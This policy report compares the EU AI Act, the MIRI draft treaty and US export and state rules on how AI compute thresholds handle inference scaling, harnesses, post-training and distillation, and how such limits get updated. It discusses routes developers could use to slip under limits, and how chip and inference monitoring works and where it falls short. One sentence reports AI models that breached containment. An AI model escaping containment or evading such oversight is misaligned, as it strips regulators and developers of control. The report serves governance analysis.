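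Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that retrains somebody else's model becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model that took 10^25 FLOP, the allowance is about 3.3 × 10^24, more than three times the size of run that the MIRI draft would ban. If a company exceeds the allowance on a model that already carries systemic risk, the European Commission (2025) presumes that the new version carries it too, and the company must notify the Commission. The guidelines are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

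The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, applies its limits to training runs instead. It defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning, self-play and large searches over training settings. It counts operations either as 16-bit equivalents or in the number format the developer used, whichever gives the higher total, so developers can't halve their count by switching to 8-bit numbers.

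Besides the general limit of 10^24 FLOP, the draft bans any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. The commentary says this rule is meant for models that exist before the treaty starts. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of their developers had published the parameters. A treaty cannot stop people from using those models, but it might stop them from retraining them heavily. Read literally, the rule also covers new models, because the draft defines post-training as any training run after pre-training. It would forbid a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10^23 of reinforcement learning, even though the total is below 10^24.

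| | EU AI Act and guidelines | MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the main number | Above 10^25 FLOP, a presumption of systemic risk | Above 10^24 FLOP, a ban |
| Unit of the count | One model over its whole life | One training run |
| Retraining an existing model | Provider's duties for an outsider above a third of the original compute | Approval above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^23 |
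| Generating synthetic data | Inside the count | Outside the definition of a training run |
| Prompting and ordinary use | Outside the count | Outside the count |

The draft's definitions leave open whether successive runs on the same model add up. If each run is counted separately, a developer could do ten runs of just under 10^22 FLOP each, nearly 10^23 in total, without having to report any of them. A cumulative rule like the EU's would close this loophole in the text, but inspectors would still have to discover that the ten runs trained the same model.

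### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models often give better results when they work through more steps before answering. When OpenAI announced its first such model, o1, in September 2024, it published a chart showing that scores on a difficult mathematics test rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more computation when answering.

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the effects on regulation would depend on whether developers spent the extra inference compute on serving customers or on training the next model. Later that year, his *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) gave an example that fits the MIRI draft closely, in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27.

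The example depends on how much training extra inference can replace. Ord cites a 2023 analysis by Epoch AI in which increasing inference tenfold did about as much as increasing pre-training 3 to 10 times. If *k* is the increase in pre-training that matches a tenfold increase in inference, a model trained with *T* FLOP and run with *m* times the usual inference performs like one trained with *T* × *k*^log₁₀(*m*). For *T* = 10^24 and *m* = 10,000, the result is about 8 × 10^25 at *k* = 3 and 10^28 at *k* = 10. Ord's figure of 10^27 implies a *k* of about 5.6, which is within Epoch AI's range.

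The formula eventually stops working, because performance often levels off after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude. Ord says that getting past such a plateau takes substantial research and engineering, which companies are doing. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. The gains are largest on tasks with a checkable answer, such as some mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time.

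Ord does not want regulators to abandon compute thresholds. Models above a threshold also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be those trained with the most compute. This is a good defence of the EU's threshold, which picks out leading models for closer scrutiny and works as long as that ranking holds. It does little to support a ban, which has to keep every model below the limit safe in absolute terms. Extra inference makes those permitted models more capable, even if larger models would be more capable still.

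He also describes a two-part threshold that would cover models pre-trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and smaller models, above perhaps 10^24 FLOP, whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference. He concedes that this would lose some of the clarity that makes thresholds useful.

### How long does the cost last?

A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, while heavy inference costs money each time it is used. If heavy inference stayed expensive, few people could use it to get around a limit on training compute.

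Ord has argued in a separate post that the burden will last, because reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which users then have to pay for. He cites OpenAI's o1 chart, where 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference.

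Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the price of reaching any fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. To solve about 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens (short pieces of text) in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the price fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. The price falls partly because smaller models catch up with larger ones, reasoning becomes more concise, the software for running models improves and chips get cheaper.

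Epoch AI gives reasons for caution about the falling prices it reports. Below some size, a model is probably too small to be generally capable, however well its developers train it. Small models that learn from large ones also do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle in practice, so the fall in price may look steeper than it is. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found, from a large set of benchmark prices, that the price of a fixed level of performance fell remarkably fast, but it added that much of the recent progress had needed more expensive models.

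These figures mean that, under a ban, high prices would delay dangerous uses of AI. If the price of a dangerous task fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, one that is 10,000 times too expensive today would become affordable in about four to six years. The decline might slow under the MIRI draft, which restricts research into more efficient chips and training methods, but people would still have today's models and could keep looking for cheaper ways to run them.

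Epoch AI was also sceptical of the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's compute axis, and Ord's slopes come from a handful of points. In another study, at much smaller scale, a change of algorithm more than doubled the return on reinforcement learning. The efficiency of reinforcement learning matters to drafters because it affects how much of the gain in capability a limit on training compute would miss. If reinforcement learning is as inefficient as Ord thinks, most gains will come at inference, which no existing count includes, but if it is efficient, more of them will come from training that a limit already covers.

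The growth in spending may also be a poor measure of how much inference has contributed. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that spending has risen partly because models now complete larger tasks, and that most recent progress probably does not come from unsustainable spending on inference. A second Redwood Research article looked at the longest tasks that leading models finish about half the time. The models did them for roughly 3 per cent of what a person would cost, and that share had not risen as the tasks got longer. If this is right, the training limit still restrains more of what models can do than Ord's example suggests.

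### Many attempts at once

A user can also run the same model many times on one problem and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time would then have about a 92 per cent chance of solving it in 50 tries, using 50 times the compute. Attempts by the same model often share the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. The user also needs a way to recognise the right answer. Epoch AI notes that Ord's estimates mostly leave this method out, so the returns on inference may be better than he reports.

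Copies can also divide a large job among themselves, and the number of chips only loosely limits how many can run at once. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, an October 2026 report estimated that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents (copies of a model that each work through a task alone) at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open ones.

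Longer reasoning uses chips that could otherwise run more copies of a model. By Ord's arithmetic, a hundredfold increase in inference per task cuts the number of copies that can run to a hundredth. Applying this crudely to the October estimate would still leave between 330,000 and 1.7 million copies. Neither the EU's rules nor the MIRI draft counts copies when measuring a model against its threshold.

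### The software around the model

A harness is the software that runs a model on a task. It controls what input the model receives, what information it keeps from one step to the next and which tools it can use. Changing the harness doesn't change the model's parameters, so it uses no training compute.

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. People can solve all of the games, which come without instructions. The same model scored very differently depending on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, at a cost of 26,098 dollars, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, at 18,817 dollars.

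The two harnesses differ mainly in how they handle memory. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra had to write notes and choose which to carry forward. The Provider Adapter used features that OpenAI had designed for its own models. It preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that the model could build on earlier work.

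ARC Prize repeated the test at six levels of reasoning effort. The Standard scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, while the adapter scores were all at least 96.7 per cent. The lowest adapter score, with reasoning effort set to none, was 34 points above the best Standard score, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same setting, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens. A cap on inference compute would therefore also have missed this gain.

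One benchmark can't show how large the effect is on other tasks. These games have fixed rules and clear goals, and a player who forgets the rules between moves is at a disadvantage, so better memory may help less with other work. Astra's training may also have prepared it to use OpenAI's features, and some of the gain would then come from training compute, which a threshold does count. ARC Prize does not claim that the result makes Astra an artificial general intelligence.

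The episode also shows that a technical body could easily misread such tests. A widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW admitted making the same mistake in its launch coverage. When both models were scored on the Standard harness, the gap was 55 points instead of 92.

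A harness can also give a model tools. In another ARC Prize test, Astra could write and run code, and it built small programs for individual games, including one that solved mazes and one that predicted how guards would move. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

The MIRI draft is unclear about research on harnesses. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that does not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting (giving a model written instructions). But according to its commentary on restricted research, a ban would need to cover advances in inference algorithms. Drafters would have to decide which passage applies to software like OpenAI's memory features, which ordinary programmers could also build for harmless reasons.

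### Training after the main run

Developers once used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), that began to change around September 2024, when new reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning models made it productive to scale up post-training. Epoch AI estimated that these techniques could cut the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. In its illustration, a model that would have cost 200 million dollars to pre-train and 2 million to post-train needed only 20 million dollars of pre-training if the 2 million was spent on the new techniques.

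This is Epoch AI's main explanation for why GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and still outperformed it on tasks such as coding and search. Both compute totals are estimates, and the tenfold saving is estimated from limited data and varies between benchmarks. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI would have needed more time, experiments and good training data to apply the methods at GPT-4.5's scale, and competitors were pressing it to release something.

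The EU and MIRI both count the compute used for reinforcement learning. Even so, on this estimate, a technique that barely added to total compute shifted the capability reached with a given amount of compute about tenfold. The MIRI draft's 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training would not have stopped this kind of change. At the old ratio, post-training took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, so even a model pre-trained with 10^25 FLOP would have stayed within the post-training limit. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need inspectors' approval, which would give the coalition a chance to refuse a new method.

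Savings this large are hard to repeat. Once post-training takes up a large part of training compute, tripling it nearly triples the total. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the rapid growth in post-training to last little more than a year, after which total training compute would rise again. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had reportedly already used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord puts the reinforcement learning at about 10^26 FLOP and sees no significant improvement from it. The rule that Heim and Koessler preferred counts only pre-training, so it would have left out about half of that model's training compute.

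The compute used for experiments is another large omission. Epoch AI compared only the final training runs of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, and it thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop overall. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The EU counts resources that contribute directly to a model's parameters, which would seem to leave out most failed trials. MIRI's definition includes large searches over training settings, but not experiments below the reporting limit.

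Models can also learn from a stronger model's outputs, which the MIRI draft treats more leniently than fine-tuning. Retraining an old model is limited to 10^23 FLOP, but training a new, smaller model on the old one's answers counts as a new pre-training run and may use ten times as much. Above 10^22 FLOP, developers may use only techniques that the Coalition Technical Body has approved, so the body could refuse to approve this one. Below that level, nobody checks. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. Such a rule would be hard to enforce because text from large models is now mixed into ordinary web data.

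A developer can also repeat the cycle, using extra inference to improve a model's performance and then training it to match that performance without the extra inference. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way in 2017, starting from random play. After 40 days and 29 million games against itself, its rating was 5,185 when it searched ahead before each move, far above the best human players. Without search, it still played at professional level, with a rating of 3,055. Ord thinks a similar process might work for language models, but notes that no company is yet known to have succeeded with it.

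The MIRI draft explicitly includes self-play in its definition of a training run, and Ord reads the EU's rules as counting inference that a developer uses during training. But the MIRI draft requires a report before a large run starts, while the EU's oversight depends on the developer placing the model on the European market. Ord worries that a company could therefore greatly improve its best model without outsiders knowing. The European Commission narrows this gap somewhat by reading "placing on the market" to include internal use that is essential to providing a product or service to others.

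### Training spread over several sites

Splitting a run between data centres does not change the number of operations, so a count of FLOP covers it as long as somebody adds the parts together. Large developers also split runs, for reasons other than concealment. According to a transcript quoted in *GPT 4.5*, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company had to train GPT-4.5 on several clusters because no single one had enough compute.

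The MIRI draft tries to deal with this through its definition of a cluster. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if people network them to perform workloads together. The last condition would cover a training run split among sites linked by ordinary internet connections. Inspectors would still have to find out that the sites were working on the same model, so the draft also restricts research into distributed training that would let developers work outside monitored facilities.

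### Could inspectors watch inference instead?

Inference runs on the same chips as training, so tracking chips could in principle allow inspectors to monitor both. The MIRI draft would require every cluster larger than 16 H100-class chips to be in a declared facility. Inspectors there could measure power use, heat and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check the declarations.

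Those checks are meant to detect banned training while allowing inference. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables would let a facility run existing models but not train large new ones. The cables would not show what the models were used for. Scher and colleagues say that verifying whether somebody is creating a new model is much easier than verifying that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for such work to matter much. A technical body would have to review that judgement for every stronger model released before the treaty took effect.

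Chip monitoring is much better at limiting widespread use of heavy inference than at limiting its use on a few important tasks. Running millions of agents takes a great many chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. But Ord warns that someone could use enormous amounts of inference to get high performance on just a handful of problems, such as finding information needed to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. He also expects data centre monitoring and chip export controls to become less effective as inference spreads to more providers.

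The 16 chips that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored would cost about 500,000 dollars at 2025 prices. Astra's full ARC-AGI-3 run with the better harness cost less than 4 per cent of that at OpenAI's prices. The comparison is loose, because prices are a poor guide to chip time and a model as large as Astra might not fit in the memory of 16 chips. Smaller open models would fit more easily.

To close this gap, inspectors would have to look at what people ask models to do. AI companies already do some of this monitoring, such as detecting users who want help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how comprehensive it is. They accept that a treaty controlling inference would need more invasive measures than their own, which is one reason they want to limit training before anyone builds a model that is dangerous to run.

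## How have governments kept their own compute limits up to date?

The US has the longest record of revising a computing limit, through its export controls on powerful computers. From the early 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell computers above a set speed to certain countries, and by 2002 presidents had raised that speed nearly a thousandfold. Governments first set legal thresholds for training compute in 2023, and none appears to have revised one by December 2026.

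### Raising the limit on exported computers

The US government measured the speed of computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Training compute, by contrast, is a total number of operations. Officials wanted to keep fast computers away from foreign programmes that might use them to simulate nuclear explosions, design weapons or break codes.

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) gives most of the limits in the table below. In 1996 the government began sorting countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan were in the first tier and needed no licence. Countries in the fourth, which included Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. From 1996 on, the table gives the limit for the third tier, which included China, Russia and India.

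| Announced | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new unit |

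Computers were getting faster so quickly that a fixed limit would soon have covered ordinary machines. A typical new desktop in 2004 reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, several times the limit of ten years earlier. The Bureau of Export Administration also raised the second tier's limit, to 33,000 MTOPS in March 2000 (*Revisions to License Exception CTP*, 2000) and to 45,000 that October (Bureau of Export Administration, 2000). Both times it cited continuing technological advancement in the computer industry.

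Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), counted seven revisions to the limit between 1993 and January 2002. According to its report *Export Controls* (2002), they raised the limit nearly a thousandfold in eight years, and most came in the last two. That is about 2.4-fold a year, close to the lower estimates of how fast better software cuts the compute needed for training. A government can therefore change a limit at roughly the speed an AI ban would need if software progress is slow.

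The export limit only went up, though, whereas a ban's limit would have to come down. Each increase freed exporters from paperwork and took nothing from anyone who already had a computer. Lowering a limit on training compute would forbid runs that were legal the year before, perhaps after companies had bought the chips for them. Computer makers had good reason to tell officials that the limit was out of date, but AI developers, who know most about their own efficiency gains, would have a reason not to report them.

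### What the auditors found

In the National Defense Authorization Act of 1998, Congress required the president to submit a written report justifying each increase. The report had to cover whether other countries already sold computers between the old and new limits, what military uses such computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. The act also set a level above which exporters had to notify the government of sales to the third tier, and required the president to wait six months after reporting to Congress before raising that level. The increases announced in July 1999 therefore took effect in February 2000. Congress later shortened the waiting period, and the 2002 increase took effect 62 days after it was announced.

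GAO reviewed these reports and repeatedly found them inadequate. The 2002 increase began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. The president's report predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, running at close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002. It named ten companies, but when GAO contacted them, only Unisys was making such a server. Commerce had not done its own study of foreign supply. Its officials told GAO that industry had made its case informally, and senior officials said the department lacked the resources to do one.

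Demand was also low. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one. The Defense Department's figures showed that computers at or below the new limit could meet 98 per cent of its military computing needs. Defense officials said the administration had based the limit on the market and on what it thought it could control.

The Commerce Department disputed the findings, saying it had consulted other departments, foreign partners and an industry advisory panel, and had considered everything the law required. The State Department accepted that the president's report had gaps but thought its conclusion was right, because buyers could link small computers together and reach high speeds anyway. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had concluded that such a cluster did not match a single powerful machine. The president's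 report did not mention that the two departments disagreed on this central technical question.

The industry panel was the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, the closest thing in this history to a standing technical body. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes such committees as a mix of government officials and representatives of firms that make controlled goods. The panel proved useful in May 1999, when it reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed this nine months later. The limit was still only 28,000 MTOPS after the increase of August 2000.

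The panel's finding was correct, and it also supported the looser controls that its industry members wanted. The government had no independent experts assigned to check such advice. An AI treaty body that relied on developers for its estimates would have the same weakness, except that developers would want the body to conclude that the limit was still tight enough.

### Ten years to replace a bad unit

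Presidents could change the limit quickly, but replacing the unit it was measured in, MTOPS, took over a decade. A Stanford study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded in November 1995 that MTOPS had become a poor benchmark for export control. In December 2000, GAO reported that government and industry experts agreed it was outdated, because it handled new processor designs badly and did not account for clusters. The advisory committee had examined three replacements by then, but none solved the problem of clusters. In January 2001, President Clinton said he would like to end the controls because there was no meaningful standard, but the 1998 act required him to keep them.

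GAO had recommended an expert panel in 2000. Commerce told the auditors that it was already reviewing the matter and did not convene the panel until 2004, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). The panel agreed on a new formula, Adjusted Peak Performance, which measures a machine's peak rate of 64-bit arithmetic and gives extra weight to vector processors, which are designed for scientific work. Other governments accepted the formula in December 2005 through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary forum that coordinates export controls by consensus. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into American law on 24 April 2006, more than ten years after the Stanford study.

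The new unit came with a looser limit. Of the 29 computers Commerce had licensed for export under extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would have needed no licence under the new rule. GAO could not work out why officials had chosen 0.75 over the other limits they had considered, because the officials had not recorded how they reached their decision. Defense officials replied that the technology was changing too fast for anyone to list all its military uses, which the law required. They may have been right, but they had not asked Congress to change the requirement.

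Both kinds of update matter for an AI ban. Lowering a limit of 10^24 FLOP would change only the number, like the increases from 1994 to 2002. Deciding whether to count extra inference, or compute used to generate training data, is more like replacing MTOPS because it changes what is measured. A body that can revise only the number couldn't make that decision.

In 2002 the United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS without first getting the agreement of the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose limit remained at 28,000. State Department officials feared that this would make it harder to agree on other controls. In 1993 the United States had similarly relaxed its limits ahead of Japan, which protested and raised its own by less. Members of an export control group can set different limits like this without breaking any binding rule, but a party to an AI ban that raised its own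 limit would be in breach.

The United States was also slow to adopt an increase that had been agreed internationally. The Wassenaar members agreed on another increase in December 2009, but the president's report on it did not reach Congress until 7 February 2011, about 14 months later, according to a copy of the American rule in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The rule that carried out the change came after that report.

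Outdated thresholds also wasted inspectors' time. The 1998 act required officials to visit third-tier buyers who had computers above 2,000 MTOPS, and a later amendment let that figure rise with the notification level. By January 2002 about 700 visits were overdue. The official responsible told a US commission that the Chinese government set the schedule for visits in China, and that some of the outstanding visits concerned computers no longer advanced enough to control.

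### The European Union's power to change its number

The EU has a quicker procedure for updating its compute threshold than most legislatures have. Article 51 of the AI Act sets the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP. It also tells the European Commission to amend this figure when necessary "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art" (*Article 51, EU AI Act*). The Commission does this by delegated act, which changes specified parts of a law without a new vote on the whole. Under Article 97, the European Parliament or the member states' Council can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

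The article names algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for changing the threshold, but these can justify opposite changes. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a threshold meant to cover models as capable as those that took 10^25 FLOP to train in December 2023, when negotiators settled the Act, would need to fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 three years later. Heim and Koessler pointed out that cheaper hardware can be a reason to raise the threshold.

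Most of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare local companies some of the regulatory burden. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and a way for companies to rebut the presumption. The economist Bertin Martens, of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, expects hundreds of models to pass 10^25 within a few years and doubts that anyone knows how the Commission will supervise them all, according to 聯合新聞網's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*.

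Raising the compute threshold would be consistent with the EU AI Act. The Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which it defines by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model must be more capable to qualify as those models improve. A ban on dangerous AI would instead need to apply to a fixed level of capability. European regulators could therefore have good reasons to raise their threshold in the same year that treaty officials, using the same data, have good reasons to lower theirs.

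The Commission has not yet used the power. In July 2025 it was planning to brief member states that September on updating the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that nine months later the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, though governments and experts had urged one. An online copy of the law from September 2026, in *AI Act Documents*, still gives 10^25. There was no sign of a delegated act by the start of December, when the figure was about three years old.

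The EU did amend other parts of the Act. In 2026 it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), an online briefing last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025 and published the first of these standards only in October 2026. Under a ban, waiting for late technical work in the same way would leave an outdated limit in force.

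### The European scientific panel

Article 68 of the AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts selected by the Commission. The panel advises the Commission's AI Office on matters including which models to classify as posing systemic risk. It can also send the office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the criteria for systemic risk. The Commission can then designate the model even if its training used less than the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A well-informed panel could therefore help catch an efficient model without a change to the threshold. Companies whose models exceed the threshold can argue that those models do not present systemic risks.

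The panel cannot change the threshold and has no deadline for reviewing it. The Commission appointed its experts only in June 2026, although the Act entered into force in August 2024 and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The 60 experts serve two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*.

The panel's early work has been about incidents and risks. It contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment. At its second regular meeting, on 23 November 2026, it discussed how to begin work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions neither a qualified alert nor advice on the compute threshold.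 An alert could have stayed confidential, but the panel had probably not sent one, since it was five months old and still choosing its topics.

### The American figure of 10^26

The United States first set a numerical threshold for training compute in President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. These figures were interim, and the order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that kept the general figure of 10^26, but it never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before regular updating had begun.

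California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, adopted the existing threshold of 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must assess each year whether the law's definitions still fit the technology and recommend changes to the legislature. Only the legislature can change the threshold, by passing another bill.

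An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027, overseen by a new expert board. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, for reasons that went well beyond this clause. SB 53 kept the yearly review but doesn't let officials change the definition themselves.

In California, a bill passed in the autumn normally takes effect the following January. If the department's first review in 2027 led straight to a successful bill, the new figure would probably apply from January 2028, more than two years after Newsom signed SB 53. If efficiency tripled each year, a model trained just under the old threshold by then could match one that would have needed about 12 times as much compute when he signed the law. The delay matters less for SB 53 than it would for a ban, since the law mostly requires large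 developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

New York's RAISE Act also uses a 10^26 threshold. It was due to take effect in January 2027, so it had no record of updating by December 2026. If states copy each other's thresholds, compliance is simpler for companies, but several laws need amending when the shared number goes out of date.

### The chip rules that took a year to correct

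American controls on AI chips are the best-documented case of a government tightening a computing limit. On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences for selling advanced chips to China. The rule applied to chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and connections to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. The processing score is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

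Nvidia's A100 met both criteria. It does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and its connections carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia had a large market at stake, and by November 2022, about a month after the rules came out, it was offering Chinese customers the A800. That chip calculated just as fast but avoided the limits because its connections carried only 400 gigabytes a second.

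The bureau issued a new rule to close this loophole on 17 October 2023. The rule dropped the test of connection speed and relied on the processing score. It also added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to avoid the limit. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but the government told Nvidia on 23 October that the requirements already applied to its most powerful data-centre chips.

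The correction took 375 days from the first rule to the second, and 406 days to the general effective date. That is faster than the 600 days for the Novichok listing. But in 406 days, a fixed limit on training compute would loosen about 3.4-fold if training became three times as efficient each year, and about 22-fold if it became sixteen times as efficient each year. Nvidia also designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits, and the government did not require a licence for it until April 2025.

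The bureau could act within about a year because a single agency wrote the rule and did not need to hold a vote or invite comments before publishing it. The bureau also had clear evidence, since Nvidia sold the A800 openly and published its specifications. A treaty body would seldom have such good evidence about a more efficient training method, because developers can keep such methods secret.

### Which numbers have moved?

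| Rule | Who reviews it, and when | Who must act | Changed by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US computer export limit | Commerce and other departments, with no fixed interval | President, with a report to Congress | Yes, seven increases by 2002 and a new unit in 2006 |
| US chip export rules | Commerce, with no fixed interval | Commerce | Yes, tightened after 375 days |
| US executive order of 2023 | Commerce, regularly | Commerce | No, revoked in 2025 |
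| EU AI Act | Commission, when necessary, with advice from the scientific panel | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | No |
| California's SB 53 | Department of Technology, yearly from 2027 | Legislature | No, first review due in 2027 |

So far, governments have changed their compute limits only through executive decisions under export control law. The president could raise the computer limit within months, and the Commerce Department could correct its chip rule in a year. The arrangements in Brussels and Sacramento look most like standing scientific review, but they have not yet changed any limits. They are very new, so it would be unfair to count them as failures.

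Letting officials change a limit without a new law is not enough to keep it up to date, however. The European Commission has had that power since 2024 but has not used it, while member states press for a higher threshold and the experts it appointed are still organising their work. Officials had an urgent reason to act in the computer case, where sales were being lost, and in the chip case, where there was an obvious workaround. A treaty could create some of that urgency by setting a date on which the limit falls unless officials decide otherwise.

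The American rules could be changed quickly, but this made them less reliable. In three reports, GAO found that officials set a limit first and justified it poorly afterwards. An unjustified increase in an export limit let some powerful computers be exported without a licence, and an unjustified cut in a treaty's limit would give angry governments a reason to leave the treaty. An executive that can change a limit quickly can also drop it, as Trump did with the 10^26 reporting rule on his first day back in office.

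## Could an AI ban be worded so that it needs less updating?

Governments have found compute limits hard to revise, so the drafters of an AI ban could look for wording that goes out of date more slowly. The alternatives to a fixed number of operations all become outdated in some way, and several are better suited to regulation than to a ban. The most durable option is probably a layered text like the CWC's, in which a broad prohibition still applies when a numerical limit is out of date.

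### Limits on what a system can do

A capability threshold could prohibit parties from developing, keeping or running any AI system able to do AI research without human help, as measured by tests in an annex. It would cover such a system however its developer built it, even if its abilities came from heavy inference or a better harness. The wording would also need updating less often, because a dangerous ability will probably still be dangerous when it costs a tenth as much to produce.

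Some AI companies already apply capability thresholds to their own models. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It added safeguards and still released the models. A ban would have to stop a model when it reaches such a threshold, and preferably earlier.

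Stopping it earlier is difficult. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the trained system can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict this in advance. According to Caputo (2025), scaling laws let regulators roughly predict a model's abilities from the resources used in pre-training, but evidence is growing that the era of ever-larger pre-training is ending. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that dangerous properties will probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. They also warn that a legal trigger based on such properties would give developers a reason not to look for them. That reason would be stronger under a ban, because a developer would lose its model after a bad test result.

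In a ban, a capability limit therefore works best as a reason to order a training run stopped. Under the MIRI draft, the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), which would run the ban, could ask for copies of a model during any monitored training run and order a pause if it found worrying abilities. This check would not cover runs below 10^22 FLOP.

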